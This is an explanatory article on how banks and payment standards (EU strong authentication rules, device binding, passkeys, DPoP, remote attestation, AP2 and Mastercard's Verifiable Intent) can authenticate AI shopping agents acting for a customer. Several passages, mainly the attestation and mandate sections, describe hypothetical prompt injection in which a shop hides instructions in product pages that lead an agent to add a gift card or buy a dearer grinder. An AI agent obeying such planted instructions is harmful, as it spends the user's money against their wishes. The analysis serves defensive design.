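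### Does strong authentication reduce fraud?

The latest figures come from the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) by the EBA and the European Central Bank (ECB). Fraud across the European Economic Area reached 4.2 billion euros in 2024, up 17% on the year before. That was about 0.002% of the value of all payments, or 2 cents in every 1,000 euros. For card payments, the share was 0.033%, or 33 cents.

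Card payments with strong authentication had lower fraud rates than those without it, but for bank transfers the rates were higher with strong authentication. The EBA and ECB think this is probably because banks mostly apply it to larger or riskier payments.

Suppose, for example, that strong authentication cuts fraud on risky transfers from 1% to 0.2%, while safe transfers have a fraud rate of 0.05% without it. If a bank authenticates only the risky transfers, they will still have four times the fraud rate of the safe ones, even though authentication has prevented four-fifths of the fraud on them.

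The card figures are also hard to interpret. Card fraud was about seventeen times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where strong authentication may not be required, than when it was in the same country. The difference in rules may explain some of that gap. But thieves may also prefer foreign shops because police have more trouble pursuing thieves across borders, and thieves who can't get past strong authentication may move to places that don't use it. Contactless purchases complicate the comparison further, since many of them skip authentication but require the thief to have the physical card.

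Even so, the card figures are fairly encouraging. Banks may skip authentication when a payment looks safe, which should lower the fraud rate for unauthenticated payments, but that rate is still higher than the rate for authenticated ones. Strong authentication therefore seems likely to prevent a good deal of card fraud, though these rates don't show how much.

Strong authentication does much less against a fraudster who persuades the customer to approve the payment. Manipulation of the payer accounted for more than half of the value of fraudulent bank transfers in 2024. The EBA (2025) concluded that strong authentication still works against the kinds of fraud it was designed for, but that new measures are needed as manipulation grows. Fraudsters can also manipulate agents by planting instructions. The figures stop in 2024, before agents were buying much, so they don't include a fraud rate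 for agent payments.

### When the agent holds both factors

An agent has no body, and anything it "knows" or "has" is data. Suppose Ines gives her banking password to the company that runs her agent, and lets the agent read her text messages because her bank sends one-time codes by text. The agent enters the password and then the code. Both are correct, and the bank may see nothing wrong.

But Ines is no longer the only one who knows the password. The one-time code was supposed to show that she had her phone, but the agent obtained it without touching the phone. Anyone who breaks into the operator's server can now get the password and read the next code as it arrives, so in the calculation above, the chance of getting the second factor once the thief has the first is now nearly 100%.

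A single break-in at the operator could also expose every customer's account. Suppose the operator has 100,000 customers and a 1% chance of such a break-in each year. The average loss is 1,000 accounts a year, the same as if each customer faced a separate 1% risk. With one operator, though, most years would have no losses, and a break-in would expose all 100,000 accounts at once.

Banks have some chance of noticing when software logs in as a customer. The Council of the European Union allows them to analyse the device, the internet address and the customer's usual behaviour, and a login from a data centre may stand out. Such a login suggests that software is at work, but the bank can't tell from it whether Ines sent the software. The large US banks found in October that customers do give agents their passwords.

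A fingerprint is harder to hand over, at least when the phone checks it and the key never leaves the phone. The operator can't approve payments with a copy of Ines's fingerprint stored on a server, so if her bank requires this kind of approval, the agent has to come back to her. A bank that recognises customers by voice over the telephone has less protection, because software can imitate a voice.

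### What Ines's approval proves, and when

In the safest arrangement, the agent fills the basket and Ines approves the payment on her phone, as she would if she had done the shopping herself. The bank then has good evidence that a person whose finger the phone recognises was present and approved a payment of 80 euros to Coffee Corner. As with any signature, that doesn't prove she understood what she was approving.

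Many people will want an agent that doesn't interrupt them. Christopher Waller, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, has argued that AI shopping changes what banks need to authenticate, as reported in PYMNTS's *Fed’s Waller Says AI Shopping Changes What Banks Need to Authenticate* (2026). Suppose Ines approves "a coffee grinder, up to 80 euros" at 9 p.m. and goes to bed. At 3 a.m. the agent finds one and buys it. Her fingerprint was genuine, but the bank has lost several things it would normally have:

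- The payee. Nobody knew at 9 p.m. which shop the agent would choose, so no code could include it.
- The exact price. A maximum can stand in for this, as the current rules already allow.
- Her presence. She was there at 9 p.m., and the bank learns nothing about whether she still wants the grinder six hours later.
- A last chance to catch a mistake. If someone hijacked the agent at midnight, Ines never sees the strange name on the screen.

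Ines can keep some of this if she names the shops in advance. Article 5 allows one code for a batch of payments if the code is specific to the total and the named payees. She could perhaps approve 200 euros across three shops she knows, although the rule seems to have been written for payments the payer has already decided on, such as a company's payroll. It can't cover a shop the agent has yet to find. For that, Ines would need to sign limits in advance, and the bank would have to rely on them instead of her approval of the particular purchase.

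### Letting another company run the check

The bank can let another company carry out strong authentication. Under Article 87 of the April text, the payer's payment firm must sign an outsourcing agreement with any technical service provider that provides and verifies the factors. The most likely example is a phone wallet that checks a fingerprint before a card payment. If such a provider fails to support strong authentication, it is liable only for direct financial damage, up to the amount of the payment, which is 80 euros for the grinder.

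The Council of the European Union requires banks to let firms with a payment initiation licence rely on the bank's authentication procedures, so these firms don't need to run their own check. If the company behind Ines's agent had this licence, it could send her to her bank's approval screen and start the transfer once she had agreed, without needing her password.

Article 87 doesn't seem to stop that company from running the authentication itself, though it would need an agreement with each customer's bank, including Ines's. A bigger worry is that the company whose software makes the purchase would also confirm that the customer had approved it. An attacker on its server could order a grinder and then confirm that Ines had agreed. The EBA still has to draft the requirements for these agreements, and it would make sense for different companies to do the two jobs.

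Customers could also approve payments with the EU digital identity wallet. EU law requires every member state to offer one by the end of 2026. About a year later, larger banks will have to accept it for online identification when a customer asks to use it. The bank could send the amount and payee to the wallet, which would sign them after Ines unlocked it with a PIN or a fingerprint. The bank would then check the signature.

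It is not entirely clear how this fits the payment rules. The Council of the European Union's chapter on authentication mentions the wallet only once, to require the EBA to take account of it when reviewing the technical standards. The bank might need an outsourcing agreement with the wallet's provider, because the wallet checks the fingerprint, or it might not, because the bank checks the signature itself. Either way, this doesn't help an agent that finds a grinder at 3 a.m., since Ines has to wake up and unlock the wallet.

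## Binding a key to a device, and to running software

When Ines approves a payment, her bank checks the signature from her phone against a public key in its records. The check is only useful if the bank has filed the right key under her name. Banks call this device binding, and it usually goes something like this:

1. Ines installs the bank's app, which asks the phone to create a key pair in protected hardware. This may be a separate chip or a walled-off part of the main processor. The hardware can sign with the private key but has no command for handing it over, so neither the app nor Ines can copy it. Engineers call such a key non-exportable.
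2. The hardware may add an attestation, a statement signed with a key that the phone's maker installed. It confirms that the new key is in protected hardware and perhaps that each use requires a fingerprint or PIN.
3. The bank checks that the person holding the phone is Ines. It might ask for her password and a code it has texted her, have her tap her bank card on the phone, or compare a selfie with her passport photo.
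4. The bank sends a fresh number and the phone signs it, which proves that the phone has the private key.
5. The bank stores the public key in Ines's customer record.
6. When Ines approves a later payment with her fingerprint or PIN, the hardware signs and the bank checks the signature with the stored key.

The phone compares the fingerprint with those stored on it and never sends it to the bank, so the bank learns only that somebody passed the phone's check. That could be Ines's son, if she has added his fingerprint. A thief who has seen her type the phone's PIN could also add a fingerprint, although the app can set the phone to disable the key whenever someone adds one.

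### Enrolment is the weak point

The check on who is holding the phone is much weaker than the cryptography in this procedure, which a thief has almost no chance of breaking. The check may require only a password and a text message. A thief who passes it on another phone gets a key that is bound to Ines's account and protected by that phone's hardware as well as hers would have been. The thief can then approve payments with their own fingerprint, and every signature will be valid.

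Banks have to keep enrolment open because people lose and replace their phones. Suppose 300,000 of a bank's million customers register a new phone each year, and one registration in 10,000 is fraudulent:

300,000 × 1/10,000 = 30

The bank would register 30 thieves' phones a year without anybody breaking a key.

The European Commission's technical standards require two factors when a customer registers a device remotely (Article 24). If she has lost the phone that supplied one of them, the bank needs another way to check her, such as a card reader, a letter or a visit to a branch. If a customer still has her old phone, the bank can ask her to use it to approve the new one. The bank can also keep her payment limits low for the first few days.

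Texted codes are vulnerable because the phone company decides which SIM card receives messages for Ines's number. In a SIM swap, a fraudster persuades the company to move her number to a new card and then receives her codes. UK organisations reported almost 3,000 unauthorised SIM swaps to the fraud-prevention body Cifas in 2024, up from 289 in 2023. The count doesn't separate swaps that led to a stolen bank account from those that failed. Fraudsters can also talk the customer into reading out the code.

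### Adding a card to a phone wallet

A phone wallet such as Apple Pay or Google Pay adds another company to the enrolment. Ines types in her card number, and the wallet company passes it to her bank with information about her phone. The bank can accept the card, refuse it or ask for a further check. If it accepts, the phone gets a stand-in card number. When she pays, the phone checks her face or fingerprint and the bank accepts the result.

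If a thief has added Ines's card to another phone, the wallet will check the thief's face, find that it matches, and let the payment through. Engineers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Pennsylvania State University found that this could happen with cards from major US banks. Their paper, *In Wallet We Trust* (USENIX Security, 2024), examined six card issuers, including Chase and American Express. The banks let the wallet choose how to check the person adding the card, so an attacker could face only a weak check based on personal details, even if the bank also offered a stronger one.

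Help Net Security's *Stolen, locked payment cards can be used with digital wallet apps* describes how fraudsters could keep buying things online after the victim had reported the card stolen and the bank had replaced it. This was partly because banks treated some kinds of payment differently, so a lock that stopped one-off purchases might still let a recurring payment through. Taqi Raza, one of the researchers, told UMass Amherst that the main cause was "unconditional trust" between the cardholder, the wallet and the bank.

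The researchers warned the companies before publishing, and Google began working with banks on the problems in Google Pay, so these attacks may well fail today. The researchers tested whether the attacks were possible, not how often thieves used them.

It is still unclear who should insist on a strong check. Apple and Google say the card issuer is ultimately responsible for approving a new card, according to Which?'s *How fraudsters could steal your card without it ever leaving your wallet*. But the US researchers found that issuers left the choice of check to the wallet. Which? also identifies texted codes as a weakness at many banks. EU banks will be less able to leave that choice to the wallet once the new two-factor rule for stand-in card numbers applies.

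An agent company could easily end up in the wallet's position. If it stores Ines's card and tells her bank that it has checked who she is, the bank will have to decide how much to trust that check.

### Passkeys that stay on one device and passkeys that travel

A passkey is a key pair that replaces the password for one website or app. The device uses it only at the web address where the user created it, so a fake banking site can't collect a signature that works on the real one.

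Some passkeys are device-bound, meaning they can't leave the device. Others synchronise: Apple, Google or a password manager encrypts the private key and copies it to the user's other devices. If Ines loses her phone, she can recover her synchronised passkeys by logging in to her account on a new one. With device-bound passkeys, she would have to enrol again at every bank and shop, and each new enrolment would give a thief another chance to enrol before she does.

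Synchronising a key weakens the claim that it is "something only the user has". A signature from a device-bound key shows that one particular phone took part, while a signature from a synchronised key shows only that one of the devices in Ines's account did. That device might be an old tablet, or a phone that a thief has just added to the account. The bank now depends on how carefully Apple or Google checks people who say they have lost access to their account and want it back. Some services also let users share passkeys with family members.

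Under the current EU standards, payment firms must take measures to prevent anyone from replicating a possession factor (Article 7). A synchronised passkey is designed to be replicated, though only to devices that the account accepts, so whether it qualifies is debatable. US guidelines are clearer, allowing synchronised keys at the middle of three assurance levels and requiring a non-exportable key at the top.

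When a customer registers a passkey, the device normally reports whether the passkey can be copied. A bank could therefore accept a synchronised passkey for viewing a balance and ask for a device-bound key before moving money.

### What stands in for the phone on a server

Ines's agent usually runs on a server that its operator rents from a cloud company. It may move to a different machine tomorrow, and nobody is there to touch a fingerprint reader. The easiest solution is to store the agent's private key or password in a file, but anyone who can read the file can copy it. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards agency NIST, warned that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs.

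A hardware security module protects the key better. It is a tamper-resistant device, often rented from the cloud company, that holds keys and signs on request. As with the phone's hardware, the private key doesn't leave the device. But the module signs for any program that has permission to ask, and the operator's administrators decide which programs have that permission.

With confidential computing, the processor runs a program in an enclave, a region of encrypted memory that even the server's owner can't normally read. The agent can keep its key there while it works. The enclave can also give outsiders evidence of which program is running inside it. An ordinary hardware security module doesn't do this for the programs that use it.

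A workload identity is a short-lived credential for one running program. SPIRE, a widely used system for issuing these credentials, has a helper on each machine. When a program requests a credential, the helper checks details such as the program's user account, the exact software package it came from and the cloud machine it runs on. Otsuka and colleagues explain that SPIRE compares these with the details registered for that identity, so a rogue program on the same machine can't get another program's credential just by requesting it. If the details match, the program gets a certificate, often valid for about an hour, which it must renew before it expires.

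| Stand-in for the phone | What it protects against | What an attacker with the operator's administrator login could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware security module | Copying the key | Ask the module to sign, for as long as the access lasts |
| Enclave | Reading the key from memory, even by the server's owner | Run the same software with different data |
| Workload identity | Long use of a stolen credential | Register another program under the agent's name |

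Operators can combine these methods, for example by giving a workload identity only to a program in an enclave. But none of them replaces the fingerprint check, which makes a signature from Ines's phone evidence of a person as well as a device. The server's signature gives the bank evidence of a machine that belongs to neither Ines nor the bank, and usually not to the operator either.

Somebody also has to enrol the agent's public key by telling the bank that it belongs to the agent Ines uses. If the bank relies on the operator's word, an attacker inside the operator can register a different key in the same way. It would be safer for Ines to approve the agent's public key on her phone, so that the new binding depends on one the bank already has. NIST wants agents to have their own credentials, tied to the identity of whoever operates them, but notes that this is harder with consumers, because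 companies have little control over the agents their customers bring. The FIDO Alliance, which develops the passkey standards, is in the early stages of looking at agent credentials that could be bound to a user's identity.

Ines could run the agent on her own laptop instead of the rented server. But if it runs under her user account, it can use whatever that account can use, including saved logins, and its actions look like hers. NIST suggests confining local agents to a sandbox, a closed-off environment where they can run programs without reaching the rest of the computer.

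### Tokens that work for only one key

An agent normally logs in once and receives an access token, a string of characters that lets it make certain requests for a limited time without logging in again. Most are bearer tokens, so anyone who finds one in a log file can use it until it expires.

Proof of possession fixes this by tying the token to a key. One widely used method is DPoP, which Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, set out as an internet standard. If Ines's agent has an account at Coffee Corner, it works like this:

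1. The agent creates a key pair. It asks the login server for a token and sends the public key along with a signed proof that it has the private key.
2. The server issues a token tied to that public key.
3. With each request to the shop, the agent sends the token and a new proof:

   proof = Sign(private key, type of request, web address, time, unique number, hash of the token)

4. The shop checks the signature and the details, and makes sure that the proof comes from the key to which the server tied the token. If anything doesn't match, it refuses the request.

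The hash in the proof is a short value calculated from the token. Any change to the token changes the hash, so nobody can use the proof with another token.

A thief who steals only the token can't produce a proof, but malicious code running inside the agent can, because it can ask for signatures just as the agent does. Fett and colleagues point out that such code could also prepare proofs with future dates and send them elsewhere for later use. The server can prevent this by requiring each proof to include an unpredictable number that the server has just supplied.

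DPoP also proves less about a purchase than the approval on Ines's phone. The phone's signature covers the amount and the payee. A standard DPoP proof covers the type of request and the web address but not the contents of the order, so the same proof would be valid for a grinder at 80 euros or one at 800. The encrypted connection should stop outsiders from changing the price on the way, but if Coffee Corner later has to show what the agent ordered, the proof won't help much. The standard lets developers add more of the request to the proof, which seems well worth doing for payments.

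The main alternative is mutual TLS. TLS encrypts traffic to secure websites, and normally only the website proves its identity with a certificate. With mutual TLS, the agent also presents a certificate, and the server can tie the token to it. WorkOS's *Sender-constrained tokens* (2026) describes both methods as solutions to the same weakness in bearer tokens.

Mutual TLS works well between two machines that connect directly. But an agent's order may pass through several machines, such as a gateway and then a payment service, and Otsuka and colleagues note that the original sender's identity is lost after the machine where the first secure connection ends. They describe a draft standard that adds signed proofs to the messages themselves, so that the sender's identity can reach later machines too. The payments company Block already uses workload identities and tokens of this kind together in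 production, which suggests that the approach works at least for a company that controls its own systems.

### Standards for agents' keys

Much of the official work so far concerns that easier situation. In February 2026, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked whether agent identities should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries, and how to enforce this. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), and NIST now plans a project to demonstrate how agents can identify themselves and prove what they are allowed to do.

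That project is meant to start with agents inside companies. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources, which is how a shop would see Ines's agent, for possible later work. NIST has moved faster on tokens. On 15 September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting them from misuse. Jadhav (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, reports that the guidelines cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens. They are written for government agencies and their cloud providers.

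Other proposals cover agents that will deal with strangers. *Agent Identity Registry* (2026) is a draft on the website of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards but has not adopted this draft. It would give the highest trust tier to agents whose identity is anchored in security hardware. Other agents could still register at a lower tier, because many legitimate agents run without such hardware. Coffee Corner could infer from a higher tier that an agent's key is hard to copy, but not that its operator is honest, because a fraudulent operator can rent the same hardware.

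### Remote attestation, step by step

A signature looks the same whether the key is in an enclave or in a text file. If Ines's bank wants to know where the agent's key is and which software is using it, it can ask for remote attestation. Details vary between chips, but with an enclave it goes roughly as follows:

1. The bank sends a fresh number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
2. As the software loads into the enclave, the processor measures it by calculating a hash of it.
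3. The enclave creates a key pair. The processor then signs a report:

   report = Sign(chip's key, measurement, fresh number, enclave's public key)

4. The bank checks that the chip's key has a certificate from the manufacturer and that the chip has no known security hole. It compares the measurement with the value it expects for the approved software.
5. If everything matches, the bank records the enclave's public key as the agent's. Alternatively, it encrypts an existing key so that only this enclave can open it, and releases that.

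In a made-up example, the bank expects the measurement 7c1e40 and releases the key when it receives that value. If the operator changes one line of the program, the measurement might become 05ba97, and the bank won't release the key.

If the operator gives the bank the expected value, a match shows only that the operator is running the version it says it is. To show more than that, somebody independent has to read the program, build it and calculate the hash, and repeat this after every update. A shopping agent might be updated every week.

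The measurement may also miss the AI model, which makes most of the agent's decisions. Many agents send their questions to a model on another company's servers, so a report on the agent's program doesn't cover the model. If the model runs inside the enclave, the processor can measure it too. Otsuka and colleagues describe a proposal that includes a hash of the model in the agent's identity, so that any change to the model invalidates the identity.

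Attestation depends on the chip keeping its own key secret. In 2025, the TEE.fail attack extracted an attestation key from an up-to-date Intel server, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. With such a key, an attacker can forge a report for software that isn't in an enclave. The attack requires physical access to the server, so it is less worrying in a well-guarded data centre than in a rack in the operator's office.

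### What a valid report leaves open

If the chip is sound, a valid report is strong evidence that this software was running on this chip with this key when the bank asked. It doesn't show that the agent's next order will be a good one. Suppose a shop hides an instruction in its product page telling shopping agents to add a gift card to the basket, and the agent reads the page and obeys. The agent's program hasn't changed, so the measurement still matches, and the enclave signs the order with the proper key.

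The report also doesn't show who controls the server account. Somebody who steals the operator's cloud login could start a second copy of the approved software on the same type of chip and connect it to a different customer database. The new copy would have a new key, but its measurement would match. The bank could ask for a separate credential from the operator, as in GLEIF's proposal for companies, but the thief might be able to use that too.

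Attestation also doesn't show whose wishes the software follows. An operator could write an agent that favours shops that pay the operator a commission, and the chip would measure that program as accurately as any other. Even without that bias, identical software may serve 100,000 customers, so the measurement doesn't distinguish Ines's order from anyone else's. To connect this key to her, the bank needs a statement she has signed herself that names the key and sets out what the agent may do with it.

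## Giving an agent limited authority in a signed mandate

A mandate is a signed statement that links an agent's key to its principal, limits what the agent may do, and sets an end date. If Ines signs one on her phone, her bank can check a purchase the agent makes at 3 a.m. against those limits without waking her.

### Older ways to pay without being there

Banks have long made payments for absent customers. The arrangements differ in how much the customer settles beforehand.

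| Arrangement | What the payer fixes in advance | What can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Standing order | Payee, amount and dates | Nothing, until the payer changes the order |
| Card on file | One merchant and the terms of the agreement | Often the amount and the date |
| Variable recurring payment (UK) | Usually the payee, with a maximum per payment and per period | Amount and timing, within the limits |
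| UPI Circle (India) | A named second person and, for payments without further approval, a spending limit | Payee, amount and timing |

With a variable recurring payment, the customer approves the limits once, using two-factor authentication, and a licensed payment firm can then start payments within those limits. The UK's largest banks first had to offer this for transfers between a customer's own accounts.

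UPI Circle is part of UPI, India's instant payment system. An account holder can let up to five other people pay from the account, each using their own phone. The holder can approve every payment or let the other person pay without approval. When the service launched in 2024, the limits for payments without approval were 5,000 rupees per payment and 15,000 rupees a month, roughly 50 and 150 euros.

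Those limits closely resemble the ones Ines wants for her agent. But a UPI Circle user trusts the judgement of a relative or an employee, who, unlike an agent, can't be copied. A variable recurring payment requires less trust because the payee is usually fixed, but a fixed payee prevents the agent from buying from a shop it has just found.

### Acting as Ines or acting for Ines

If the agent logs in to Coffee Corner with Ines's password, it impersonates her. The shop's records show that Ines placed the order, and the shop can't block the agent without locking her out too. With delegation, the agent uses a credential that names both Ines and the agent.

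OAuth, the family of standards that websites use to let one application reach an account in another, already has a way to do this. Under its token exchange standard from 2020, the agent gives the login server a token that represents Ines and another that represents itself. In return it gets a new token, which in simplified form might contain:

subject: Ines

act: shopping agent 4471

scope: place orders

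expires: 03:10

"Act" is short for actor, the party using the token. If the server leaves that line out, the shop sees only Ines, so the agent is again impersonating her. With it, the shop can give agents lower limits than people, keep separate logs, and block agent 4471 while Ines keeps shopping.

But the login server signs this token, so the shop learns what Ines wants only through the server. The actor line may also contain only a software identifier, not the name of the company that runs the agent.

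South and colleagues add a signature from the user. Their design has three credentials:

1. Ines logs in to an identity provider, a service that already vouches for users to websites. It issues an ID token with information about her.
2. She registers her agent there. The agent gets its own ID token, which can include a unique identifier and a description of what the agent can and can't do.
3. She signs a delegation token. It contains hashes of the other two tokens, the limits on what the agent may do, and an expiry time or an address where others can check whether she has revoked it.

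A shop that trusts the identity provider can verify all three. The hashes prevent a thief from attaching Ines's delegation to a different agent.

Ines would probably prefer to write her limits in ordinary language. South and colleagues think this is too imprecise to enforce by itself, since a model may misread "nothing too expensive". They suggest that a model translate her words into structured rules, which ordinary software enforces once she has reviewed them. An attacker who tricks the model afterwards still can't get past the rules. The weak point is the review, since Ines has to notice if the model has translated "coffee things from my usual shops" into permission to buy anything from any shop. South and colleagues leave the reliability of these translations to later work.

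### The mandate as a set of purchases

Once the limits are structured rules, a mandate defines a set of permitted transactions, C. Suppose Ines signs one for December that covers three shops. If the agent has already spent s euros under it, then

C = all purchases where the shop is on her list, amount ≤ 80, s + amount ≤ 200, and the date is no later than 31 December

The checker tests whether each order p is in C. Suppose the agent has spent 60 euros and then places two orders, one after the other.

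| Condition | Grinder from Coffee Corner, 80 euros | Kettle from Coffee Corner, 75 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Shop on the list | Yes | Yes |
| At most 80 euros | Yes | Yes |
| At most 200 euros in total | 60 + 80 = 140, yes | 140 + 75 = 215, no |
| By 31 December | Yes | Yes |
| In C? | Yes | No |

The kettle costs less than the grinder, and Coffee Corner doesn't know what Ines's agent has spent elsewhere, so the shop would have no reason to refuse the sale. Only someone who keeps a running total of the agent's spending can apply the monthly limit, and keeping that total gets harder when several copies of the agent are spending at once.

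### How a purchase works under the Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably stop attackers from planting instructions in what an agent reads, so it treats every agent as a possible attacker. Ordinary software, not an AI model, must do all the checking.

AP2 splits a mandate in two. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the payment firms. While the agent is still looking, both are "open" and contain only limits. Once it has chosen something, it adds "closed" versions for that one purchase. With Ines asleep, a purchase goes like this:

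1. In the evening, the agent drafts the open mandates from what she has asked for.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary software without an AI model, shows them to her. She approves with a fingerprint, for example.
3. The trusted surface signs both open mandates. Each contains the agent's public key, and the payment mandate also contains a hash of the checkout mandate.
4. At 3 a.m. the agent finds a grinder. Coffee Corner creates a checkout with the goods and the price, and signs it.
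5. The agent fills in the closed mandates and signs them with its own key. Both contain a hash of the shop's checkout.
6. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, the firm that supplies the means of payment, such as a wallet company. The firm checks them and issues a payment token for this purchase.
7. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to Coffee Corner, which checks them and starts the payment.
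8. The shop's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout. Afterwards the processor and the shop each return a signed receipt.

The closed payment mandate contains the exact amount and payee, so it works a little like the code from Ines's phone that is valid for only one payment. But the agent signs this mandate with its key, and Ines has signed only the limits.

If a shop isn't sure what the buyer wants, it can return an error that brings her back to approve the order herself. This might well happen if she asked for "a good grinder" without naming a model.

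### Writing Ines's limits in AP2

AP2 has ready-made rules for amounts, payees, shops, products, payment methods and dates. A checker must treat any rule it doesn't recognise as failed, so an old system can't ignore a new kind of limit.

Ines's limit of 80 euros per purchase is easy to express, but AP2 could be clearer about the units. It defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, so 80 euros should be 8000, but the documentation's example is 100.50, which looks like dollars and cents. If Ines's agent writes 8000 and a payment firm reads it as whole euros, her limit becomes 8,000 euros.

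The limit of 200 euros a month is harder to set. AP2's budget rule caps the total the agent spends under one mandate and doesn't reset monthly, so she would need to sign a new mandate every month. AP2 also has a rule for using a payment mandate repeatedly, but it is difficult to reconcile with another part of AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, under which an agent may not present a further open mandate unless it has received a rejection of the last one. For now, the protocol seems better suited to single errands than to an allowance. The sample mandate in the documentation is for buying a particular pair of gold trainers from one shop, for up to 200 dollars, within an hour.

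The product rule matches product identifiers, often the shop's own stock numbers, so Ines can't use it to allow "any burr grinder". The agent would first have to list the models she would accept. If she leaves the rule out, the mandate doesn't restrict which goods the agent can buy.

### Whose key signs for Ines?

AP2 allows two answers. In the first, Ines already holds a digital credential from an issuer, perhaps her bank, and signs the mandate with the credential's key. A shop or payment firm that trusts the issuer can then accept her mandates whichever agent she uses.

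In the second, the company that provides the agent shows her the limits and then signs the mandate with its own key. Shops and payment firms have to decide whether they trust each such company. The company must prevent the agent from accessing the signing key.

The second version is easier to launch because customers don't need a new credential. But it proves much less about Ines, because the signature shows only that the agent company claims she agreed. The shop does learn of at least one company that has vouched for the order, though. With Ines's own credential, the shop can trace the order to her but may not learn who runs the agent, since AP2 leaves identifying agents to other protocols.

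AP2's sample mandates carry the key of an agent provider. If most companies copy that pattern, a "signed mandate" will often be one that the operator signed.

### Mastercard's three layers

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) is a draft format for much the same evidence. Its signatures form a chain in which each layer specifies the key that must sign the next.

| Layer | Who signs it | Key it names | What it contains | How long it lasts |
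|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credential provider | Ines's device key | Details such as her email address and the last four digits of her card | About a year |
| 2 | Ines's device | The agent's key | Her limits | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3, payment part | The agent | None further | The final payment, for the card network | About 5 minutes |
| 3, checkout part | The agent | None further | The final order, for the shop | About 5 minutes |

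To check the payment, the network first verifies the credential provider's signature, then uses the device key from layer 1 to verify Ines's limits, and finally uses the agent's key from layer 2 to verify the payment. The two parts of layer 3 contain the same hash of the shop's checkout, so nobody can pair the payment for a grinder with an order for something else.

If Ines approves the final basket herself, two layers are enough. Layer 2 then contains the actual price and shop, expires after about 15 minutes and doesn't name an agent key, so the agent only passes it on.

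In Mastercard's format, the user's device always signs the limits. This seems to tie an agent to a person better than a company's statement that the user agreed, although it still depends on the enrolment check that linked the device's key to the user's name.

The format also separates limits that software can enforce from descriptions it can't. Software can compare an amount, a payee or a shop with the mandate, but Mastercard treats a product's name, brand, colour and size as background information. So if Ines asks for a black grinder and the agent buys a red one, the order can pass every check.

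Mastercard makes no claim that the format satisfies the EU's two-factor rules, and leaves disputes and the enrolment of customers outside it.

### What each company checks, and what it keeps

Both designs show the shop only what it needs of Ines's payment details, and show the payment firms only what they need of her shopping details. Her signed limits replace some details with hashes, and the agent reveals only the details each checker requires. If her mandate lists three shops, Coffee Corner can confirm that it is one of them without learning the other two.

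This also means that few companies see the whole purchase. Under AP2, the work divides roughly as follows.

| Company | What it receives | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee Corner | Checkout mandates and payment token | That the order matches the checkout it signed and fits the limits on shops and goods |
| Credential provider, and the card network if it takes part | Payment mandates | Signatures, and the limits on amount, payee, budget and dates |
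| The shop's payment processor | Payment token, possibly with the payment mandate inside | That the token is for this checkout |
| Ines's bank, if it isn't the credential provider | A payment request, perhaps with a signal that an agent took part | Her balance and the risk of fraud, as usual |

Ines's bank, which knows the most about her, may therefore never check the mandate. It can do so only if it acts as the credential provider or if the network passes the mandate on to it.

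Afterwards, the mandates and receipts show what Ines approved, what the agent chose, and what the shop and the processor accepted. In a dispute, somebody has to gather both the checkout mandate and the payment mandate. AP2 lists the shop and the shopping agent as possible sources of the first, and the payment firms and the shopping agent as possible sources of the second. Only the agent is listed for both, and its operator may be the company that Ines is complaining about. AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone has to keep these records, or how to retrieve them.

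### The standards are still in progress

On 28 April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that it would develop standards for agents, starting from AP2 and Verifiable Intent. Google says in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that the donation is meant to keep AP2 independent of any one platform.

Two groups share the work. The Payments Technical Working Group, chaired by Mastercard and Visa representatives, is writing specifications for purchases by agents. A new Agentic Authentication Technical Working Group covers how users delegate to agents in general. Its chairs come from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, and its vice-chairs from Amazon, Google and Okta. According to the FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, one goal is to let agents sign in for users without holding their passwords or keys, and to let users revoke that access.

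Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as the layer that coordinates who may do what, and Verifiable Intent as the layer that proves it. Google helped to develop both, and in practice they overlap a good deal. The working groups will review and change them, so a shop that builds for AP2 version 0.2 today may have to rebuild.

PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* reports that EMVCo, the card networks' joint standards body, has also proposed an "intent layer" for card payments by agents. The stated reason is that a valid card credential can show a bank that an agent is able to pay, but not that it should make this particular purchase.

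### A bad purchase inside the limits

A signed mandate shows that a purchase is one of many that Ines allowed, but not that the agent should make it.

When she approves 80 euros to Coffee Corner on her phone, the set of payments her code permits has a single member. Her December mandate permits every product at three shops for up to 80 euros. Suppose Coffee Corner sells a grinder for 45 euros and an almost identical one for 80. It hides a line in its web page telling shopping agents that the cheaper model has been recalled. The agent believes it and orders the expensive one:

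- Ines's signature on the limits is genuine.
- The agent's signature on the order is genuine.
- Coffee Corner is on her list, and 80 is not more than 80.

The order is in C, so every check passes, and Ines has overpaid by 35 euros. The shop's signature doesn't help her, because it proves only that the offer came from the shop. If she had approved the purchase on her phone, she might have noticed the price, but she wouldn't have known about the hidden line.

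AP2's design assumes that this can happen and relies on the limits to contain the damage. Under this mandate, Ines can't lose more than 200 euros. But the limits are less effective against an attacker who tries the same trick on many customers. If a manipulated page gets the agents of 1,000 customers to overpay by 35 euros each, the shop gains 35,000 euros without exceeding anybody's limit.

Ines can make C smaller by listing fewer shops or naming exact products. But then the agent has less freedom to find a bargain and will have to ask for her approval more often. People who get too many requests tend to approve them without reading, which South and colleagues call prompt fatigue.

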